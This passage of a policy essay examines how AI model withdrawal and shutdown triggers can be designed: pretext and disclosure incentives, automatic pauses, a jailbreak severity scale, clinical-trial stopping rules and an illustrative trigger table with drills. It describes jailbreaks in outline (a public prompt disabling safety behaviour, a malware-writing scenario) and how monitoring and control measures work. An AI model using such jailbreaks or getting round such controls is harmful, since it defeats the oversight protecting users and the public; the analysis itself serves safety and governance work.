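An official with broad discretion can punish a company for unrelated reasons and call it a safety measure. Outsiders may not be able to tell this from honest caution, because the official may withhold the evidence in either case. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, points out that the government settled the Fable 5 dispute through private letters. Officials had quarreled with Anthropic before, so that secrecy makes it hard to dispel the suspicion of a pretext, though it doesn't prove one.

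Maldonado wants companies to receive written notice, a chance to respond and fix the problem, firm deadlines and a right of appeal. Before restricting a closed American model, the government would also have to show that people couldn't already get the same ability from open-weight or foreign systems. That would make it harder to single out one company, because officials would have to examine other models. But it would bring back the problem that the FRONTIER Act's definition is meant to avoid, in which a dangerous model escapes restriction because others are equally dangerous.

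The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau restrict a model only after a written finding by CAISI, the department's testing center. An official with a grudge would then need the testers' cooperation, though the same secretary oversees both offices, which weakens the separation. The requirement would also delay an urgent order if the testers were slow.

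Bright-line triggers offer less protection against pretext if officials can choose when to enforce them. Manheim gives the example of managers who apply promotion criteria selectively to justify decisions they made for other reasons. The AI Kill Switch Act defines an incident so broadly that officials could similarly ignore thousands of incidents and then issue an order over a single incident at a company they disfavor.

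An official's failure to act is harder to challenge than an order to withdraw a model. A company that receives an order has a strong reason to sue, but people endangered by a model that stays on may not know about the danger. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, wouldn't oblige the Secretary of Commerce to act on an outside reviewer's report. This problem is worse for judgment-based triggers than for bright-line ones, because outsiders can see when an official ignores a published limit. Congress could require a written answer to every outside reviewer's report within a few days. Officials would then spend time answering weak reports and would have to keep some answers secret to avoid revealing vulnerabilities to attackers.

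### When disclosure leads to a recall

Officials often learn about a fault only because a company tells them. Maldonado shares Ben Murphy's worry that the Fable 5 order will make companies less open. Less openness could weaken later bright-line and judgment-based triggers, since both depend on information from developers.

Suppose a company discovers a flaw that nobody else knows about. If it reports the flaw, it faces a 30% chance of a $400 million recall, an expected loss of $120 million. If it says nothing, it faces a 10% chance that the flaw comes out anyway and costs it $800 million, an expected loss of $80 million. A company that considered only its own finances would stay silent.

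The government could discourage concealment by punishing it more severely. If discovery cost the company more than $1.2 billion, reporting would be cheaper. But a company can avoid such penalties by not looking for flaws, so the government would also have to require testing.

It could instead make reporting less costly. Maldonado suggests the procedure used for ordinary software, in which security researchers tell the company about a flaw in confidence and set a deadline for fixing it. Regulators would step in only if the company missed the deadline. If this halved the chance of a recall to 15%, the expected cost of reporting would be $60 million, and the company would do better to report. However, the flaw could still be exploited in the meantime. Anthropic's improved classifier for Fable 5 took more than two weeks, so the company would have to restrict the model while it fixed a sufficiently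 dangerous flaw.

Maldonado also wants a standard system for rating jailbreaks, so that everyone means the same thing by "severe risk". A company could then predict what would happen if it reported a flaw. But it would also have a reason to argue for a lower rating, as with any other threshold.

Some disclosure continued after the Fable 5 order. OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face breach in July and GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research in November. But outsiders can't count the flaws that companies found and didn't disclose, so they can't tell from these examples whether disclosure has become less common.

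### What the defenses cost

Secret tests are hard to prepare for, but Manheim notes that they tend to become less secret as people see the results and work out what the tests measure. Secrecy also conflicts with the purpose of a public commitment, because customers won't keep fallbacks for a trigger they don't know about and outsiders can't check whether the company obeyed it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the limit and the consequences but keep the test questions secret and replace them after each use. Someone then has to keep writing new questions as difficult as the old ones.

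Random checks work well against persistent cheating. If an inspector visits on a randomly chosen 5% of days, a company that breaks a rule on 60 days has about a 95% chance of a visit on at least one of them, compared with 5% for a company that breaks it on a single day. Random checks can therefore expose a service that routinely runs without its classifier, but they are a poor defense against one catastrophic lapse.

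Independent testers exposed Volkswagen, so they may be the most valuable defense against a developer that deliberately cheats. But they need their own funding and access. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for funding and couldn't run their own tests, while its external safety panel was independent but inspected infrequently. After Challenger, a presidential commission called for a safety office with independent funding and direct authority. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority, and its local safety offices still got their funding from the activities they oversaw. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting another known fault. For AI, independence would mean paying for scarce experts and letting them examine valuable models, which creates more opportunities for theft.

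Several signals are harder to game than one, provided the same trick doesn't defeat them all. Manheim gives the example of a school that adds tests in more subjects, which doesn't help if students cheat on every test. Suppose each of three signals misses 20% of dangerous systems. If they fail independently, only 0.8% of dangerous systems get past all three, but if one trick defeats them all, 20% still do. A complaint rate, a security log and an outside test are therefore better than three questionnaires. But if any one signal can stop the service and each independently has a 2% false-alarm rate, the combined rate is almost 6%.

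Penalties for false reports must be large when cheating is hard to detect. If a false report earns a company $500 million and has a one-in-five chance of discovery, the penalty must exceed $2.5 billion to make cheating unprofitable. Volkswagen agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and paid $1.5 billion to resolve civil claims, together about $7,300 per affected car, in addition to earlier settlements. The law already banned the software Volkswagen used to cheat, but the prospect of punishment didn't deter the company. Penalties this large may also make honest staff reluctant to report anything they aren't sure of. Limiting them to deliberate falsehoods would reduce that problem, but prosecutors would then have to prove intent.

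Written reasons and review are the main defense against pretext and unexplained delay, because a later reader can check whether an official or executive treated similar cases alike. But they take time, which matters most when the danger is urgent, and they may reveal details that help attackers. They can also become a formality. NASA held a formal review before every launch and collected signatures from everyone responsible, yet it repeatedly approved flights with damaged O-rings. A reviewer who sees only evidence the original decision-maker chose is likely to reach the same conclusion.

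## Designs that combine fixed triggers with judgment

Fixed limits encourage gaming, and judgment leaves room for delay and favoritism. But a withdrawal has several steps, and different steps can use different kinds of trigger. For example, a fixed condition can start a withdrawal that people then review, or people can go further than a fixed rule requires. The table compares four such designs.

| Design | What the fixed part does | What people do | What happens if nobody decides |
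|---|---|---|---|
| **Automatic pause, then review** | Stops the system | Restore it, restrict it or keep it off | The rule must specify this |
| **Presumption of withdrawal** | Sets a date for withdrawal | Judge whether the developer has shown that the system is safe | The withdrawal goes ahead |
| **Minimum response** | Sets the least the company must do | Add to it | The minimum applies |
| **Advisory limit** | Alerts a board | Decide everything | The system keeps running |

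The last column matters most when the people in charge are asleep or can't agree.

### An automatic pause followed by human review

Software can stop a system at a fixed limit and leave the next decision to people. Similarly, US reactor rules leave the restart decision to the regulator.

The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that OpenAI trains models in development without an internet connection, and that monitoring software automatically halts the training job if it detects that a model has reached the internet. For research work, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but somebody has to give that instruction, which could easily take longer than 35 seconds in an emergency.

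The faster the review, the more sensitive the limit can be. Suppose a breaker has three false alarms a month. If each review takes four hours, the service is off for 12 hours a month, or 1.7% of the time. If on-call staff can finish in an hour, downtime falls to 0.4%, and the company could accept a lower limit that catches more real faults.

The company must also decide what happens if the reviewers miss their deadline. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse, and the model could return to service. That default is risky for a model whose failures could be catastrophic. But if the model stays off until the review is done, an overworked team can keep a safe service offline for days.

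Reviewers may also get used to restoring the service. If 29 of the last 30 pauses were false alarms, they will probably expect the next one to be false too. A company can check for this by planting a few real faults in a test copy of the system and recording how many its reviewers catch.

### A presumption of withdrawal

A fixed condition can also shift the burden of proof by creating what lawyers call a rebuttable presumption. Once a model meets the condition, the company must withdraw it by a set date unless the company shows that the model is acceptably safe.

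The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. In the earlier weapons example, four of 30 volunteers succeeded with a model's help, which didn't settle whether the true success rate was above the 10% threshold. A regulator who had to prove that the rate was above 10% would fail, and so would a company that had to prove it was below. To rebut the presumption with 95% confidence, the company would need to test 29 volunteers with no successes, or 46 with only one.

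How much proof to require depends on the stakes. If missing a danger does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the withdrawal inequality gives a threshold of 10%, so the company has to bring the probability of danger below that. Suppose an alarm has raised it to 19%. A clean result on the independent second test described earlier would reduce it to under 3%. The reviewer should choose the test, because a company that chooses its own can keep testing until it gets a pass.

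OpenAI already applies such a presumption before release when it treats a model as over a threshold because it can't rule that out. After a withdrawal, California's DMV put the burden of proof on Waymo, whose cars must stay off freeways until the company shows they are safe there.

The rule also has to specify whether the model stays on while the company prepares its case. Leaving it on for two weeks may be acceptable if the danger builds over months. If most of the damage could happen overnight, the company should restrict the model first and make its case afterwards. Even with the timing settled, a large developer may produce more evidence than a small regulator can check, while a small developer may be unable to pay for the tests that would clear a safe model.

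### A minimum that people may only raise

Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale sets a minimum rating for a jailbreak and lets people raise it. The company published an early draft in July 2026, after the Fable 5 shutdown. Anthropic had complained that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and that governments had none for deciding when to act.

The scale rates a jailbreak on four axes. The first two measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm.

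| Axis | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | Existing tools can already do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| **Breadth** | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| **Ease of weaponization** | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt, or a second try, is enough |
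| **Discoverability** | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or its finder keeps it confidential | The technique is already public |

The grader adds the four scores, and the total gives a level from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring ends there and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a public prompt that disables safety behavior across many offensive tasks, which is CJS-4, and a harmless database-attack example like those in common tutorials, which is CJS-0.

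People may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has produced something exceptionally dangerous, nobody can fix it soon, or it is worse when combined with another known weakness. Raising the level corrects for totals that understate the danger. For example, a jailbreak that reveals one critical flaw in software that everyone uses would get zero for breadth, so its total could look moderate. Executives cannot lower the level to overrule an inconvenient result, although they could still press the grader for lower scores.

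### How the same jailbreak can lose its severity

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used Java component Log4j that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw became public in December 2021. In two hypothetical cases, someone jailbreaks a model that month and gets it to find the flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it then, so the capability gain is large. In another case, the model does the same thing today, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the level is CJS-0.

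Cyber dangers are hard to describe with fixed limits partly because, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out, an advanced ability today may become ordinary defensive practice later. A trigger that didn't account for this change would eventually require developers to withdraw models for abilities that free software also has.

However, comparing a jailbreak with existing tools can understate a real danger, because those tools include other AI models. If a careless rival releases a model with the same hacking ability, the capability gain from jailbreaking the first model falls, perhaps to zero, even though attackers now have two sources of help. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk is meant to avoid this problem. A company may not override a CJS level to lower it, but recalculating the level after the rival's release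 could still lower it. A safer version would compare a jailbreak only with tools whose spread nobody can now reverse, such as published scanners and open-weight models.

The scale would have narrowed the argument over Fable 5 in June. Anthropic said every model it tested could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report, which implies little or no capability gain and a level at or near zero. If the NSA was right that users could remove the safeguards, the jailbreak would have scored high on both capability gain and breadth. Officials and the company could have settled the dispute by testing other models instead of arguing about what "narrow" meant. But Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute, and the government might have preferred a different one, because the axis that can end the scoring, capability gain, matches the argument Anthropic had used in its own defense.

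### What the scale doesn't do

No CJS level requires withdrawal. Anthropic proposes to use the scale to "calibrate our response", and for the most severe class of jailbreaks it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. A mitigation could be a stricter classifier or the removal of the model, and Anthropic hasn't committed to either. To work as a withdrawal trigger, the scale would need a required action for each level.

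In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) support the scale but argue that developers, who grade jailbreaks of their own models, have a reason to understate severity because a serious jailbreak hurts their reputation. They propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. If a company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to sign off, and the decision would count in published statistics. In the longer run, they want an outside clearinghouse to grade reports for all developers.

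Somebody also has to read a report before it can be graded. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of harmful requests, and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply. Anthropic is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, but the draft scale covers only cyber jailbreaks, so it wouldn't have applied to the jailbreak Barton-Cooper reported.

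Another weakness is that the four axes describe the jailbreak but not the system it is used against. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* contrasts a customer-service chatbot with an agent that can change a company's live systems on its own. The same technique is far more dangerous against the agent. Anthropic modeled its scale on CVSS, which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. According to the article, US agencies used CVSS scores for years to decide which flaws to fix first, yet research found that choosing by severity alone was no better than choosing at random. Another score, which predicts whether attackers will exploit a flaw, could give the same protection for an eighth of the work.

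A withdrawal trigger should probably combine a jailbreak's severity with evidence that people are using it and a list of what the model can access. This makes the rule more complicated and adds more numbers that people can dispute.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style rating. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). A shared scale would make companies easier to compare, but it wouldn't remove the credibility problem that Resilient Cyber raises, because the companies being evaluated would still own the scale.

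### Limits that advise a board

Clinical trials have used fixed limits as advice for decades. A monitoring board, usually of outside doctors and statisticians, examines the results during a trial and recommends whether to continue. Checking the results repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If a drug does nothing and the board tests the results five times at the usual 5% level, it has about a 14% chance of seeing a "significant" difference at least once.

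In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published limits that correct for this. Let z be the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error. For five equally spaced looks and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the trial reaches the limit at look k if z, in either direction, is at least

2.040 × √(5/k)

| Look | Share of the data | Limit for z | Equivalent p-value |
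|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 |

The early limits are so strict because a small amount of data can be misleading. If a result just reaches the limit at any look and the drug shows no effect in the remaining data, the result would, on average, still just reach the final limit. The final limit is close to the 1.96 that a trial with a single look would use, so the board gives up little by looking early.

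The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which tested the drug propranolol on 3,837 survivors of heart attacks, followed its stopping limits. From the second look onward, z was above 1.96, and a board using the ordinary standard might have stopped the trial. The board waited until the sixth of seven planned looks, in October 1981, when z reached 2.82 against a limit of 2.23, and the trial ended nine months early. By then 7.2% of the patients on propranolol had died, compared with 9.8% of those on a placebo.

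A British leukemia trial, AML12, shows why a board might continue a trial despite a striking early result. Early data suggested that a fifth course of chemotherapy roughly halved the odds of death compared with four courses. A mechanical rule might well have stopped the trial. The board continued it because they thought the effect was too large to believe. The difference disappeared as more patients joined.

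People can also stop a trial that hasn't reached a preset limit. In February 2004 the US National Institutes of Health ended the Women's Health Initiative's trial of estrogen alone about a year early. The trial hadn't crossed any preset limit, but the hormone was increasing strokes and didn't seem to prevent heart disease, the effect the trial was designed to test.

The AML12 board and NASA, in the case of the shuttle's O-rings, both saw a warning and kept going. The board had better grounds because it had a comparison group, so each new patient added evidence about whether the early result was a fluke. NASA had no comparison group and took each safe return as reassurance. An AI company can create one by leaving a random share of users on the previous version of a model. Without one, its safety panel should be much slower to dismiss an alarm.

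An AI company would also need to adjust O'Brien and Fleming's limits before using them. They guard against ending a trial too soon, which is sensible when the early result is good news. But a withdrawal usually responds to harm, and waiting for overwhelming evidence exposes more people to it. Suppose a fault is serious enough to give a z of 4 by the fifth look. On average, z would be 1.8, 2.5 and 3.1 at the first three looks, so it would first exceed the limit at the third. In 1977 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed a constant limit, which is 2.41 for five looks. It gives the same overall false-alarm rate and would typically catch this fault at the second look. However, it is stricter at the final look, so the company would miss more of the milder faults.

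Trial boards have another advantage over most company panels because their members usually don't work for the sponsor. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of insiders. A company could appoint outsiders to its panel, but they would need access to confidential data and have to be available at short notice.

### Indicators tied to a safety argument

A board can respond more sensibly to a crossed limit if it knows which part of the safety argument has failed. Engineers often set out that argument as a safety case, in which a claim such as "this car is acceptably safe" rests on smaller claims, which rest on evidence. A safety performance indicator attaches a measured limit to one of these claims, and the claim no longer holds if the measurement crosses that limit.

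UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led its drafting. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains how a company would use these indicators on a fleet of self-driving cars. Lagging indicators count events such as crashes. Leading indicators measure earlier signs of trouble, such as a fail-safe activating unexpectedly. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. Waymo's closed-lane incidents are a good argument for that rule because the company's crash figures missed them.

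After a violation, the company looks for the root cause and chooses a response. It may make the cars drive more slowly, keep them out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet. It should also update the safety case, since a claim engineers believed has turned out to be false.

An indicator can miss a failed claim, and a company can't attach one to every claim in a large safety case. Ratiu and colleagues also warn that even a leading indicator may not give staff enough time to prevent a loss. They propose further indicators that check the first set. One detects when a serious loss has occurred without any lower-level indicator crossing its limit, which would mean the company was measuring the wrong things. This is useful for later decisions but comes too late for the people harmed. The proposal is early work and has no results from a fleet.

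Cârlan and colleagues applied the idea to frontier AI in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (December 2024). They proposed software that links indicators to the claims in a developer's safety case and flags claims that need another look, with a worked example on hacking abilities. Such software could help OpenAI keep its promise to act if something has "materially undermined" its basis for accepting a model's risk. At present, people have to notice this themselves. An indicator would alert them, provided someone had written down that basis.

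Suppose a developer claims in its safety case that no more than 10% of expert attacks get past a model's safeguards. Each week, testers try 200 new attacks, and the indicator crosses its limit if more than 20 succeed. If the true rate is 5%, a false alarm happens about once in 1,000 weeks. If it is 15%, the indicator crosses the limit in about 97% of weeks. But if the true rate is just above 10%, so that the claim is only just false, the indicator will stay within its limit in more than half of all weeks. The developer could get an earlier warning by lowering the limit to 15 successes, but at a true rate of 5% it would then have a false alarm about once every five months.

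### An illustrative trigger table

The table below is an illustration for an imagined company with one hosted model, a million sessions a day and an earlier version ready as a fallback. All the limits are invented, and another company would need different ones.

| Signal | Test | Who decides | Action | Time limit | Restoration condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attestation from each server** | Wrong measurement, or no valid result for 5 minutes | Software | Stop the server and refuse it the decryption key | Immediate | Valid attestation; classifier blocks known unsafe requests |
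| **Sessions that the classifier flags** | Sequential test reaches its limit of 10.4 | Software, then the duty manager | Roll back to the earlier version | 5 minutes; review within 4 hours | Cause fixed; new version passes the test on 5% of traffic |
| **A reported jailbreak** | Level 3 or 4 on a severity scale | Security team; an outside grader may only raise the level | Level 3: limit the affected function to verified users. Level 4: close it to everyone | Grade within 12 hours, act within 1 more | Outside testers can't get past the fix |
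| **Ability tests every 3 months** | Score above a limit set at release | Safety board; the product team has the burden of proof | Accept no new customers; withdraw the model unless the team rebuts the result | 14 days to rebut | Stronger safeguards in place; outside reviewer agrees |
| **Weekly attacks on the safeguards** | More than 20 of 200 succeed | Safety board | Any restriction, or none with written reasons | 3 days | Four weeks in a row within the limit |
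| **Any other credible sign of serious harm** | Judgment | Any one of three duty officers | Pause a function or the whole model | 1 hour; the board reviews within 24 | Written decision by the board |

The sequential test is the one described in the section on circuit breakers, with its limit set to give about one false alarm a year. The last row covers dangers that nobody foresaw. Any of the three officers can act alone, so the company doesn't have to reach its chief executive first. If the board misses its deadline, the model stays paused.

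If several triggers fire, the strictest action applies, and the company must meet each trigger's restoration condition. No one may change a trigger's limit while that trigger is active.

Suppose that at 11 p.m. on a Friday someone posts a jailbreak that gets the model to write working malware, and hundreds of people try it. By 11:20 the sequential test reaches its limit and software rolls the service back, but the earlier version has the same weakness and the flags continue. At 11:45 a duty officer uses the last row to pause the coding tools for everyone except verified customers. At 8 a.m. the security team grades the jailbreak as level 3. The outside grader raises it to level 4 because there is no quick fix, and by 9 a.m. the coding tools are closed to everyone. They return on Wednesday, after outside testers fail to get past a new classifier. Ordinary chat stays available throughout.

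Each kind of trigger had a weakness in this case. The rollback was fast but didn't help, and only a person could see why. Under the security team's own grade, the tools would have stayed open to verified customers, and attackers might have stolen some of those customers' passwords. Customers who had done nothing wrong also lost their coding tools for four days. If the malware turned out to be no better than what free tools produce, they lost them because of a false alarm.

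### Rehearsing the table

The company should test the mechanical triggers often and without warning. Each week an engineer can remove the classifier from a spare server and check that the key service rejects that server. The team can also feed marked test sessions containing known violations to a copy of the circuit breaker and time the rollback. A few times a year, the team should do a real rollback on a small share of traffic, since the copy may work when the live system doesn't.

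Drills for people should include the awkward conditions of a real emergency. A coordinator could call the duty officer at 3 a.m., make the chief executive unreachable, and have a colleague play a large customer who demands that the model stay on. The coordinator records how long each step takes and compares it with the time limits in the table. A better exercise for the safety board is to decide a set of old cases, some real faults and some false alarms, with the outcomes removed. If the board decides two similar cases differently, it should find out why before a live case arises.

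Customers need practice too. The company can announce a ten-minute shutdown a few weeks ahead and ask them to switch to their fallbacks. A hospital whose fallback no longer works will then find out during a ten-minute outage instead of one that lasts several days. The drill also gives customers a reason to believe the company would turn the model off.

Restoration is worth drilling separately because staff under pressure to bring a service back are likely to skip steps. One exercise is to give them a repaired version with a planted fault and see whether the restoration tests detect it.

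A few successful drills are only weak evidence that the procedure works. The company needs 29 in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the procedure fails less than 10% of the time. That would take about seven months of weekly automated drills or almost two and a half years of monthly drills with staff, during which people leave and the software changes. Frequent drills may also lead staff to assume that a real alarm is another drill. The coordinator should therefore tell staff that an alarm was a drill only after they have acted on it.
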